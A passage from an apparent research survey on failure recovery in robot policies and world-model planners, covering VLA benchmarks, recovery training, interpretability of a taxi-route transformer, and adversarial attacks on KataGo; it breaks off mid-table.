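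Policies do worse when several kinds of change are combined. In *VLA-GAUGE*, the average robustness score of 12 VLAs fell from 16.5 with changes from one category to 2.9 with changes from three. On the benchmark's new tasks, SimpleVLA-RL scored 8.0%, despite a reported 99.1% on standard LIBERO. Fine-tuning π0.5 for one difficult combination of changes raised its robustness score in new scenes by 31.8 points. Training it on LIBERO-Plus data, which contained more successful runs but changed only one condition at a time, raised the score by 10.9 points.

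### Mistakes on a low-cost arm

None of these scores measures what a policy does after making a mistake. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) counts recoveries on a cheap open-source robot arm. The arm's joints have some play and its movements don't repeat exactly, so even a good policy makes frequent errors.

Four policies were fine-tuned on 100 demonstrations per task, and each was run 20 times on four tasks: moving a pen, sorting coloured blocks, packing snacks into a box and putting a pen in a holder. A policy counted as recovering if it restored a valid state after a failure and resumed progress without help, even if it didn't finish the task.

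| Policy | Successful trials | Recoveries | Recovery rate | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 27 of 80 | 2 of 31 | 6.45% | 2–21% |
| SmolVLA | 26 of 80 | 1 of 31 | 3.23% | 1–16% |
| Wall-X | 41 of 80 | 8 of 39 | 20.51% | 11–36% |
| π0.5 | 45 of 80 | 8 of 26 | 30.77% | 17–50% |

The intervals calculated from these counts are wide. Six of π0.5's eight recoveries came from the snack-packing task, and it recovered from only two of 14 failures in the other three tasks.

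In packing, π0.5 and Wall-X recovered from 11 of 29 failures, while ACT and SmolVLA recovered from none of 33, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. A snack that slips from the gripper may often stay within reach, so a policy can recover by repeating an ordinary grasp. In colour sorting, however, π0.5 recovered from none of eight failures, and all four policies together recovered from one of 39.

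SmolVLA had vision-language pretraining and ACT didn't, but they performed about equally badly. The results therefore don't support a simple rule that pretraining leads to recovery.

The published recovery rates also evidently leave out some failures. Yu and Qiu count any failure event as an opportunity to recover, yet they recorded only 26 opportunities for π0.5, which failed in 35 trials, and 31 for ACT, which failed in 53. Including the missing failures would lower the rates. Even by the published count, π0.5 did not recover from 18 of its 26 failures.

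### Giving policies the same failure

Each policy on the SO-101 arm faced its own mistakes. A better policy may avoid the easy ones and be left with those that are hard to undo, so a lower recovery rate would not necessarily mean that it recovers less well. FRBench reduces this problem by causing a specified failure. Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RePO-VLA*, divide each run into three phases:

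1. The policy works normally until a critical moment, such as the start of a grasp.
2. The test software causes a failure and checks that it has happened.
3. The policy continues from the failed state, with no outside controller telling it to retry.

In the main simulation test, the software holds the gripper open for about a second as the policy starts to grasp. On ten two-arm tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 27.4% of undisturbed runs and 15.0% of runs with this failure. In randomised scenes, its success rate fell from 33.6% to 15.4%.

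π0.5 recovered less well than its remaining successes suggest. Most of them came from opening a laptop and pressing a stapler, where the failure had little overall effect, probably because those tasks depend less on holding an object. On the other eight tasks, its average success rate after a failure fell from about 20% to 3.5% in standard scenes and from about 26% to 4.0% in randomised ones.

RePO-VLA is π0.5 with two further stages of training on recoveries. In the first stage, as in *XPACE*, the policy trains on the correction but not on the mistake before it. In the second, it trains on whole recordings, including failed runs, with an additional input that rates each action from 0 to 1. Successful and corrective actions receive 1, and actions that lead into a mistake before a recovery receive 0. In a run that never recovers, the rating at step t of T is

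V × (1 − t/T)³

where V is a learned estimate of how far the run got. Halfway through, the rating is an eighth of V, so the policy can still learn from a sensible approach at the start without treating the end as good behaviour.

This input stays at 1 while the robot is running. The robot has no failure detector or planner, so RePO-VLA directly tests whether a reactive policy can learn to recover. After the simulated failure, the policy succeeded in 37.0% of runs in standard scenes and 43.0% in randomised ones. On the eight harder tasks, the averages were 25.0% and 32.5%.

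The π0.5 baseline had trained only on successful runs, so this comparison shows that recovery training helps but not which part of it matters. Liufu and colleagues state that they ran 50 trials per task, but all 20 of RePO-VLA's task scores are multiples of 10%. This suggests that they may have run only ten trials per task, which would make the scores less precise than they look.

On real robots, Liufu and colleagues had a person move an object, obstruct an arm or make something slip during each trial. π0 succeeded in 5 of 40 disturbed trials and π0.5 in 8 of 40. π0.5's large advantage on LIBERO-Plus therefore almost disappeared when the task went wrong partway through, although these tasks were hard for both policies even without a disturbance.

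More recovery data made a bigger difference. When disturbed while pouring water or folding a towel, π0.5 succeeded 20% of the time on average. RePO-VLA succeeded 30% of the time after training on 50 recoveries per task, 65% after 100 and 75% after 200. Each average covers only 20 trials, but success rose steeply as recovery data was added.

The recordings alone were not enough. In the towel task, a policy trained on the largest dataset without the rating input succeeded in 20% of disturbed trials, while one trained the same way with ratings succeeded in 70%. Liufu and colleagues also limit their claims to the types of failure they tested, and say the method does not provide recovery from arbitrary new ones.

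### Starting in the middle of a failure

FSR-Bench starts each run in a failed state, so a policy can't improve its score by avoiding the failure. In *CARE*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first recorded how policies without recovery training went wrong. They measured, for example, how far the gripper was from an object when it closed, then used the distribution of these errors to generate new failures in simulation.

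The benchmark has 36 failure scenarios across five two-arm tasks. The 21 easy ones, such as a missed grasp, usually need one correction. The 15 hard ones, such as a tipped object or an occupied target position, need several corrections or coordination between arms. The robot succeeds if it reaches a recovery target within 100 to 500 steps, depending on the task, even if it doesn't finish the task.

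The team tested three policies alone and with CARE, a system that adds a planner and a monitor. The planner, the language model GPT-4.1, divides each task into stages at the start and lists possible corrections. The monitor uses camera images to locate the gripper, the object and the target in three dimensions, mainly when the gripper opens or closes. If their positions are wrong, the monitor gives the policy a corrective instruction, such as to grasp again. The policy still produces all the movements.

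| Policy | Easy, alone | Easy, with CARE | Hard, alone | Hard, with CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT-1B | 21.8% | 25.2% | 2.6% | 6.0% |
| π0-FAST | 24.4% | 32.6% | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| π0 | 38.8% | 57.2% | 15.8% | 21.2% |

The policies in the "alone" columns had already trained on 50 corrective demonstrations for each type of recovery, and their scores show that this training left most of the hard failures unsolved. The scores do not show what a pretrained policy can do without such data.

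On the easy failures, CARE helped π0, the strongest policy, the most, by 18.4 percentage points compared with 3.4 for RDT-1B. In the Route2Step navigation experiments, by contrast, telling a policy its current step helped stronger policies less. The results may differ because CARE only tells a robot what to correct, and a more capable policy can make better use of that advice. However, about half of π0's gain on the easy failures came from one task, lifting a pot.

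In a separate test, corrective data and monitoring helped most when combined. On five tasks from ordinary starting positions, with the amount of training data held constant, π0 succeeded in 31.6% of trials. Adding only monitored execution raised this to 35.8%, adding only corrective data raised it to 40.8%, and adding both raised it to 54.8%. A policy that has learned corrections may still fail to use them at the right time without a monitor, and the monitor can do little if the policy cannot carry them out.

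Success also depended on which failures the corrections addressed. Average success was 44.4% when Xiao and colleagues generated training failures evenly across a fixed range, and 56.6% when they matched the failures to those π0 made. Both versions used the same number of corrective demonstrations and the same monitor. The number of recoveries in a dataset is therefore only a rough guide to its value, since 50 recoveries from common mistakes may improve a policy more than 50 from rare ones.

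### Separating scale from recovery data

The pretrained policies in these recovery tests date from 2024 and 2025. Ma and colleagues compare newer policies, such as LingBot-VA and Faster-WAM, but the LIBERO-Plus scores for these policies measure tolerance to altered conditions. A high score is a reason to test a policy's recovery, but it doesn't show that the policy can recover.

Newer and larger datasets tend to contain more recoveries, which makes the effect of scale hard to isolate. Hu and colleagues found a recovery in 3.68% of DROID episodes. At that rate, about 370 of 10,000 episodes would contain one, as would about 37,000 of a million. If a policy trained on the larger set recovered more often, the reason might be its general knowledge of objects and movement or the hundredfold increase in examples of recovery.

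A better experiment would train one type of policy in two series. The first would use datasets of 10,000, 100,000 and a million episodes, each with the same 370 recovery episodes. The second would keep the total at a million and vary the number of recovery episodes. If recovery improved in the first series, policies would be learning something from broader experience that transfers to recovery. If it improved only in the second, developers would still have to collect or generate recovery episodes, even for very large datasets.

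Existing experiments cover only parts of this design. Liufu and colleagues increased the number of recoveries for a fixed pretrained policy, and success rose sharply. Fei and colleagues increased the total amount of data without adding new arm movements, and success from unfamiliar arm positions rose only a little. Both results suggest that the content of the data matters more than its quantity, but neither experiment varied the scale of pretraining.

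Researchers would have to start all the policies from the same failed states and record both whether each policy resumed the task and whether it finished. The test would also need far more trials. Reliably distinguishing a recovery rate of 30% from one of 40% takes about 350 failures per policy, while the SO-101 study had between 26 and 39.

Running every policy both alone and with the same planner would then show whether the planner remains useful as pretraining grows. It would be a temporary aid if its benefit approached zero with more pretraining while the number of recoveries stayed fixed. If its benefit held steady or grew, as CARE's did on the easy failures, developers would have a reason to keep it even on their best policies.

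## When an agent fails on a detour, does it lack a map or lose its place?

Success rates measure how often a policy recovers, but not why it fails. A taxi driver who gets lost after a road closure may not know the streets, or may know them well but be wrong about which corner the taxi has reached. These two problems need different fixes. Researchers have looked for this difference inside a small neural network that gives directions in Manhattan.

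### Training a network on taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) started from records of New York taxi rides and a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as a string of symbols giving the origin, the destination, a series of moves in eight compass directions, and an end mark. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next symbol, which makes each network a reactive policy trained by behaviour cloning. The networks never received the map or any image of the street.

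The team built three training sets: 2.9 million shortest paths between real pickup and drop-off points, 31 million paths that were shortest under simulated traffic, and 91 million random walks through the streets, with each walk's endpoint treated as its destination. Each network gave a legal route for 96–99% of new origin-destination pairs.

Then came the detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, software replaced the network's move with another legal one. A random detour was any legal move, while an adversarial detour was the legal move that the network ranked lowest. The software always left enough steps to reach the destination, so an ordinary search algorithm with the map would succeed every time. These are the percentages of rides that remained valid:

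| Training routes | Type of detour | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | Random | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | Adversarial | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
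| Random walks | Adversarial | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

By a rough calculation, a single detour was usually enough to make the shortest-path network fail. Its test rides average about 38 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, about a third of rides contain at least one. Adversarial detours at this rate cut the success rate by a third.

The performance of the network trained on random walks hardly dropped until software chose most of its moves. Random walks double back and reach each intersection by many routes, so a detour rarely leads anywhere unusual. This fits the case for varied training data. The amount of training is a less likely explanation. The network trained on paths with traffic was as large as the random-walk network and processed more symbols in total, counting repeated passes, yet it was as fragile as the shortest-path network. Vafa and colleagues found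 a similar contrast in the board game Othello. With random detours on 10% of moves, a network trained on championship games completed 5% of games legally, and one trained on artificially generated games completed 97%.

### The argument for an incoherent map

Vafa and colleagues count a network as having recovered the map only if it can produce exactly the routes that the map allows. A legal next move is weak evidence of this, because many intersections allow the same moves. They therefore compared pairs of routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. A network that has recovered the map should allow the same continuations after both routes. The random-walk network did so in only half of the cases, and the shortest-path network in 10%.

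The team also reconstructed a map from each network's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a network made an illegal move. Even the random-walk network's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors added at the same rate, was much closer to the real one. The team concluded that the network's internal map was incoherent and that this caused the failures on detours.

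The comparison with random errors rules out isolated slips, but it is weaker evidence against a network that loses its place. Suppose a network has a perfect map but its estimate of the taxi's position jumps ten blocks. Its next moves will fit the wrong neighbourhood, and the algorithm may have to draw a long false street to connect them, so the drawing could be tangled even though the network's map is good.

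### Looking inside the network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the large random-walk network, which has 48 layers and represents its current state at each layer as 1,600 numbers. To find the network's characteristic pattern for each intersection, they averaged these numbers over many visits to it and subtracted the average for all intersections. On new rides, they matched the network's activity to the closest pattern and correctly identified 99.6% of intersections on at least nine visits out of ten.

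A network may not use a pattern that researchers can read, so the researchers also edited the pattern. Suppose the taxi is one block south of its destination and should go north. The researchers subtract the pattern for that intersection and add the pattern for the one a block west of the destination. If the network uses these patterns, it should now go east. In 200 such tests, it chose the move that suited the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the researchers used the patterns of random intersections and 0% without the edit.

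To test whether the network also represents streets, Beckmann and colleagues fitted a simple formula for each compass direction. Each formula predicts, from the network's current state, which intersection the taxi would reach by moving that way. The formulas were correct for 89.2% of legal moves from intersections left out of the fitting.

The network works out its position mainly from its own recent estimates. Erasing the record of past positions on rides of about 30 moves reduced the share of correct position readings from 99.8% to 14.8%. When only the last six positions were kept, the share was 91.7%.

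They also found a pattern that encodes the direction of the destination, which they call a goal compass. When they set it to a chosen bearing, the taxi travelled that way, with a median error of 18 degrees over 12 moves. When they removed it, the share of destinations the taxi reached fell from 94% to 23% for those 18 to 32 moves away, but more than 99% of its moves were still legal. Following the streets and reaching a destination therefore depend on partly separate mechanisms.

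### How the taxi loses its place

Beckmann and colleagues repeated the adversarial test on 10,000 rides, with detours on up to 75% of moves. The network stopped at the destination on 63.6% of rides, made an illegal move on 25.6% and stopped somewhere else on 10.7%. Vafa and colleagues had reported 51% for this condition, with a standard error of five percentage points. The gap is larger than chance would usually produce, so the tests may have differed in some detail.

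A single forced move did not noticeably disturb the network's position estimate. The problem builds up over many forced moves because the network's least likely move nearly always leads away from the destination, so the ride grows long while the destination is still far away. States in which the taxi had made at least 40 moves and had at least 20 left made up 32.3% of the states in the detour test, but only 0.4% in rides like those used for training. A random walk seldom gets far from where it started, and half of the training-like rides began within nine moves of their destination.

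In these rare states, the signal for the taxi's true position becomes weak. This matters because the network packs the patterns for about 4,500 intersections into a small space, with 90% of their variation in just 244 dimensions. The patterns overlap, so a signal for one intersection also partly activates others. Let w be the strength of the true signal, c the similarity between the true pattern and a wrong one (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), and r the wrong pattern's share of the remaining activity, or noise. The wrong intersection becomes the stronger of the two when

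r > w × (1 − c)

If w is 500 and c is 0.4, the noise has to exceed 300. If w falls to 170, the noise only has to exceed 102. Beckmann and colleagues measured typical noise of 50 to 90 in the same units. With thousands of intersections, some will receive much more than that.

Many of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections that allow the same moves tend to have similar patterns, so the next move is often legal even if the network has confused two of them. The network can then use its recent positions to correct its estimate. In ordinary rides without forced moves, the estimate was right again within five moves after 67.8% of slips, which is a small form of recovery inside a reactive policy.

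Confusion between similar intersections explains only some of the illegal moves. In the detour test, 32.7% of them occurred when an intersection with an overlapping pattern had become dominant. In another 9.0%, the true intersection was still dominant, but others influenced the move. The largest group, 49.0%, occurred when the true intersection's signal was so weak that an unrelated intersection became dominant.

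The researchers tested their explanation by adding the pattern for the taxi's true intersection after every move. On long rides without forced detours, the share with an illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. In the detour test, success rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, which means the edit prevented only about a quarter of the failures. The edit added the same amount each time, which may have been too little for the worst cases. Stronger edits just before an illegal move, which restored the true signal or removed the noise, made illegal moves less likely in every category. The evidence that losing track of position explains most failures is stronger for ordinary long rides than for detours.

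The same analysis weakens one of the original arguments for an incoherent map. Beckmann and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection, 94 of which had failed the test of equal continuations. In every pair, the network had the right position at the end of both routes, and the errors came later, during the continuation. When they kept the routes the same and moved the destination further away, the pass rate fell from 98.3% to 16.7%.

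### Some of the networks do lack a map

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to the networks trained on shortest paths. They also measured two smaller networks from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025). Both had trained on the random walks for six passes instead of one. One was also trained to predict its own next internal state from its current state and the next move.

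| Network | Intersections identified reliably | Next intersection predicted | Median compass error | Success with 75% adversarial detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 17.1% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 81.9% | 17.3° | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small, with additional task | 99.9% | 94.8% | 17.6° | 78.5% |

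The original diagnosis therefore seems right for the two networks that detours affected most. They have a working sense of direction, but the researchers found little trace in them of how the streets connect. The shortest-path network does contain some information about position, since a different method of reading it was correct 92.3% of the time. But edits based on that method changed the network's next move less often than edits based on averaged patterns.

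The random-walk networks have most of the map, and they fail when they cannot use it reliably. A low score on detours does not distinguish this fault from lacking a map.

### Different faults need different remedies

If an agent has no map, developers can train it on more varied routes or supply the missing information while it runs. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) describes a simulated robot that steers using only distance readings and a few other numbers. It learned to avoid walls but could not commit to a long detour when the direct path was blocked. Adding directions from A*, a standard algorithm for finding routes on a map, raised its success rate in mazes from 70.3% to 98.8%.

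The same remedy would do less for a taxi that has lost its place. A planner that searches an accurate map from the wrong intersection will return a good route from that intersection, not from the taxi's actual location. This matters for the dispute over adding planners to reactive policies, because a planner that uses the policy's faulty estimate of the current state may fail when the policy does. An agent that has lost its place needs a better estimate, perhaps from an independent sensor. Beckmann and colleagues also suggest training on long rides that are still far from their destination, which would directly test their explanation.

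Changing the training task may help the network keep track of its position. Teoh and colleagues found that, with random detours on 75% of moves, success rose from 85% with ordinary training to 95% with the additional task. Training the network to predict several moves ahead also gave 95%. With the additional task, the network lost its place less than half as often on ordinary long rides, but the task made almost no difference with adversarial detours, as the table shows. Predicting several moves ahead can also distort the map. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a tiny model on two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Because both C and D lead to E, the model also strengthened a link from A to D that was not in the data. To prevent such false shortcuts, they propose tying the predictions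 to the network's actual later states.

### How far the taxi case generalises

This is one toy domain, where the same move from the same intersection always leads to the same place. The detailed analysis covers mainly one network, the large one trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues compared the other networks using summary measurements but did not trace their errors in the same way. The smaller networks do better on detours, but they also trained for longer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

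The taxi network also has to infer its position from the origin and a list of moves, without seeing its surroundings. A car with a camera constantly gets new evidence of its position, so it should be harder to mislead about where it is. In a robot, the closest equivalent to this inferred position is probably something it has to remember, such as which steps of a task it has finished. Route2Step's slow layer often got this wrong once the robot was off route.

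Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having a map. By the 2024 definition, a network that ever produces an illegal route has not fully recovered the map, whatever its internal patterns look like. That standard is reasonable for a passenger, who only cares where the taxi goes, but a developer who wants to fix the network needs to know which part failed. Developers can test other agents by giving the policy the true state during an off-route run and leaving everything else unchanged. A large improvement would point to a poor estimate of the state, while little or no improvement would suggest that the policy lacks the knowledge to recover or cannot use it.

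## Does the world model fail where the policy fails?

A planner can rescue a lost agent only if its own predictions are accurate in the place where the agent got lost. There is an argument that they won't be:

1. The policy and the world model usually learn from similar data. If no recording shows the car beside the kerb, neither network has an example of it.
2. A learned model makes its largest errors where it has little data.
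3. A planner picks the action with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to pick actions that the model overrates.
4. Planning is therefore least reliable in off-route states, where the policy most needs help.

If this is right, adding a planner to a policy gives a robot two components that fail together.

### How a larger search can pick a worse action

Suppose the car has drifted half a metre from the middle of the lane. Its world model learned from ordinary driving, in which nobody turned the wheel more than 8 degrees. The planner searches for the turn that will leave the car closest to the middle one second later.

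| Turn of the wheel | Predicted distance from the middle | Real distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 60 cm | 60 cm |
| 5° | 12 cm | 10 cm |
| 20° | 4 cm | 150 cm |

A search that tries only the first two turns picks 5 degrees, and the car ends up 10 cm from the middle. A search that also tries 20 degrees picks that instead, and the car swerves into the next lane.

Trying more candidates makes such a mistake more likely. If each unfamiliar turn has a 1% chance of looking better than a 5-degree turn while being much worse, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with ten unfamiliar turns and 95% with 300. The real increase would be slower because similar turns tend to share errors.

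Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, describe the effect with a simple error model. The predicted cost of an action a is its real cost plus an error:

c(a) = c_real(a) + ε(a)

If N candidate actions are about equally good and their errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the chosen action looks better than it is by about σ√(2 ln N). With σ = 10 cm, that is 34 cm for 300 candidates and 43 cm for 9,000. An error shared equally by all candidates does no harm because it leaves their ranking unchanged.

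Jia and colleagues then examined why real planners fail, using short simulated tasks with a known solution. They had the world model score that solution. If it scored better than everything the planner tried, the search was at fault; otherwise, the model's scores were. These are the results for DINO-WM, a world model built on pretrained image features, using the cross-entropy method (CEM) for search. Push-T is the block-pushing task from the ID-WM experiments, and Metaworld is a set of robot-arm tasks.

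| | Push-T | Metaworld |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in which the model preferred the known solution | 29 of 34 | 0 of 67 |
| Successes with the standard search | 62 of 96 | 45 of 112 |
| Successes with four times as many candidates | 70 of 96 | 43 of 112 |

On Push-T, the world model was reliable and more search helped. On Metaworld, the larger search found plans with a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but those plans worked no better. With a second world model, JEPA-WM, successes on Metaworld rose from 27 to 34, but the increase could be due to chance.

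The fault on Metaworld lay in the predictions rather than in how the planner measured distance to the goal. When the researchers applied the same measure to the images the simulator actually reached, a successful plan scored better than a failed one 94% of the time. When they applied it to predicted images, the successful plan scored better 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

For each Metaworld task, they also had the model choose among random subsets of 30 recorded action sequences. On the tasks where it ranked the sequences worst, success fell from 42% to 32% as the subsets grew. This matches the car example, but some decline was to be expected because the researchers chose those tasks for their poor rankings.

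### Do the policy and the planner fail on the same tasks?

The Push-T and Metaworld experiments also included cloned policies. On Push-T, the policy succeeded in 41 of 96 episodes, far fewer than either planner. On Metaworld, a cloned policy beat the planners. It matched a method that uses no world model and averages the 30 recorded sequences whose start and end positions best fit the task. This averaging method solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while the best planner solved 102. Most of its lead came from placing the robot's hand correctly, since it looks up recordings by the hand's goal position.

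So a planner can do well where a policy does badly, and vice versa. But these tasks began in ordinary recorded states, and the objection is about states that aren't in the recordings.

A planner can also succeed when its scores are poor predictors of success. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) ran the candidate actions that planners had considered and compared their scores with the outcomes. In PointMaze, a maze task, the top-scored candidate at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than a random one, yet planning succeeded in 91% of episodes. Zhang and Li attribute this partly to a wide search and partly to replanning from new observations. Replanning lets an agent correct a wrong turn in a maze, but it doesn't help a robot whose first bad action knocks over a bottle.

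### Learning from failures and undirected play

The objection's weakest step is the assumption that the policy and the world model have to learn from the same data. World models can also learn from failed runs, as in *Back on Track* and in Sun and Song's experiments, where copying such runs made the policy worse.

Developers can also collect failures on purpose. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) describes a world model for a robot arm, trained on demonstrations of both the task and failures. The model predicts whether a failure will occur within a few steps, so that a separate recovery policy can take over.

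Undirected movement is another source. *Stress-Testing Offline Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Sobal et al., 2025) compared methods on reward-free datasets of controlled quality. Methods that learn a policy directly did very well with plenty of good data. Planning with a learned model did better when data were scarce, when the agent had to combine parts of poor runs, and when the environment's layout varied.

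The result for varied layouts supports another reply, that local physics may stay the same when the task situation changes. A gripper pushes a cup much the same way on the left of the table as on the right. The correct action differs, so a policy may need examples from both sides, while a model that has learned how pushing works may need examples from only one. This would also partly explain why *Back on Track* still helped when the researchers moved objects 50% further than in its training data.

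However, a network that predicts images doesn't necessarily keep local physics separate from the rest of the scene. In *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 120 demonstrations in a toy kitchen and a world model, DINO-WM, on 500 runs, 300 of them random exploration. The model's training data was therefore much broader than the policy's, but it didn't include certain objects, such as a cooker or a parcel. When these objects were in view, the model predicted in one case that a failing attempt to pick up a pepper would succeed. In another, the pepper disappeared from the predicted images.

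Their remedy was to make the scene more like the world model's training data. A vision-language model flags objects that warp or vanish in the predicted video. Software paints those objects out of the current image, the world model predicts again, and the software puts the objects back into the new video. This raised task success by up to three times. The pasted objects can't move when the robot touches them, so the method suits only static objects that the robot should avoid.

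### Keeping the planner near known data

Developers can also discourage a planner from using actions that its model knows little about. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) notes that a search that minimises only the predicted distance to the goal has nothing to keep it near the recorded actions. An uncertainty penalty adds such a restraint:

penalised cost(a) = predicted cost(a) + λ × u(a)

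Here u(a) is the model's uncertainty about the outcome, often measured as the disagreement among several networks, and λ sets its weight. Methods that maximise a reward subtract the penalty instead, as RECON's main policy does during practice.

Suppose several models of the car disagree by 1 cm about holding the wheel straight, by 4 cm about the 5-degree turn and by 30 cm about the 20-degree turn. With λ = 1, the penalised costs are 61, 16 and 34, so the planner picks 5 degrees again. If λ is too large, in this case above 16, the planner holds the wheel straight and lets the car drift further towards the kerb, because the models disagree least about that outcome.

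Filos and colleagues proposed an early version for driving, called robust imitative planning, in 2020. Several networks trained on expert driving each rate how likely an expert would be to follow a proposed path. In the most cautious version, the car takes the path with the highest minimum rating, so a low rating from one network counts against a path even if the others rate it highly. Because the ratings measure resemblance to expert driving, all the networks may give a low rating to an unusual path that the car needs to take to get back from the kerb.

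Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, added a novelty detector to DINO-WM. The detector learns from the same images as the world model and measures the reconstruction error of each predicted state, which tends to be high for unfamiliar states. The planner minimises

L = L_g + w × (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T)

where L_g is the distance between the final predicted state and the goal, L₁ to L_T are the reconstruction errors at each step, and w is the weight of the penalty.

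They tested the method in simulation with deliberately small training sets. The robot had to arrange loose particles, a rope or a cloth to match a goal image. These are the remaining distances from the goal for several weights, and lower is better:

| Task | No penalty | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.297 |
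| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 6.109 |

A weight of 0.25 improved all three tasks, although the gain on the particles was small. The paper's main results use the best weight for each task, apparently chosen on the same scenes, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Each figure is an average over only five scenes.

Jing and Boularias acknowledge that their planner is biased against unseen states. For a car beside the kerb, every plan starts in an unfamiliar state and incurs some penalty. The penalty adds up with each step, so the planner prefers a quick return to the lane, which is usually right. That preference would be wrong if the only safe way out, such as reversing along a verge, led through more unfamiliar states.

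All of these methods depend on the model's uncertainty being high when its predictions are wrong. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports a case where it wasn't. The planner had to keep to a lane and avoid obstacles, but information about the obstacles faded as its world model predicted further ahead. Disagreement among the networks identified obstacles no better than chance, because the networks had lost the same information and so agreed with one another. A penalty on disagreement therefore could not have steered the planner away from the obstacles.

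Developers can train the world model on the states the search visits instead of restraining the search. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes two methods that keep adding new trajectories to the dataset and retraining the world model on them. Both methods resemble DAgger, but they correct the world model instead of the policy.

### When the planner measures the wrong thing

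A planner may also fail with an accurate model if its score is a poor guide to the goal. In TwoRoom, a simple navigation task, an agent has to reach a point in the next room through a single door, so it may have to move away from the goal first. The usual score is the distance between compressed versions of the predicted image and the goal image, and this distance may not reflect the detour.

In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, presented at ICML 2026, Vesessook and Yang tested planners on a version of TwoRoom with a distant door. The best method that scored each plan with a single number succeeded 26.5% of the time. When the planner instead chose waypoints and a local controller moved the agent between them, success rose to between 78.8% and 92.7%. They conclude that planning can fail even when the learned representation is usable. But they also found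 that retrieving the nearest stored example was a strong alternative, so some of the improvement may not require planning.

They also identified a simpler fault. A planner might predict ten steps but carry out only three before planning again. If it scores only the tenth step, it evaluates the plan at a point the agent never reaches under that plan. Scoring the last step the agent carries out repaired performance on ordinary Push-T and TwoRoom tasks.

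Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, changed only the planner's score and left the world model unchanged. For goals 100 steps away in TwoRoom, the planner with the usual score succeeded in 13 of 50 episodes. The compressed state contained the agent's position almost exactly, but the distance between compressed states stopped growing once the real distance reached about 80 units, and it shrank slightly beyond 120. The planner could therefore improve its score by moving away from the goal. Singh trained a new score to estimate how many steps apart two images were, and the planner then succeeded in 49 of 50 episodes.

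*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar result for goals 25 steps ahead. With a learned value function, most planners succeeded nearly every time, even though their search methods differed greatly.

However, a learned score can also fail. With a less accurate world model, the agent reached only 17 of 50 goals using Singh's learned score, compared with 35 using a simple distance between estimated positions. The learned score was applied to predicted states, which differed more from real ones in that model.

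TwoRoom is also a small test with fragile results. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of one of these world models, tested the prediction that planners would do especially badly when the goal lay behind the wall. The effect disappeared with another saved version of the model. The evidence shows that a bad score can ruin planning even when the model is usable, but not how often this happens in robots.

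### Exact rules and learned judgement in Go

In the board game Go, a program can have a world model with no errors. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, searches through possible moves using the exact rules, so it always computes the resulting positions correctly. A neural network, trained on games KataGo played against itself, suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to find KataGo's weaknesses. The opponent loses to human amateurs, but it leads KataGo into unusual positions that KataGo misjudges. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the decisive loss. More search reduced the damage slowly:

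| Positions searched per move | Opponent's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. When it searched about 2,400 times as many, it still lost most games to an adversary trained to exploit it, and each move took more than an hour on good consumer hardware. Even with a perfect world model, then, an agent can plan badly if it misjudges the states that the model predicts.

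In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), the researchers tested three defences. KataGo's developers had added examples of the unusual positions to its training. The researchers themselves ran nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo trained against each other, and they also built a Go program on a different type of network. In each case they then trained a new attacker. With 65,536 positions per move, the new attackers won as follows:

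| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
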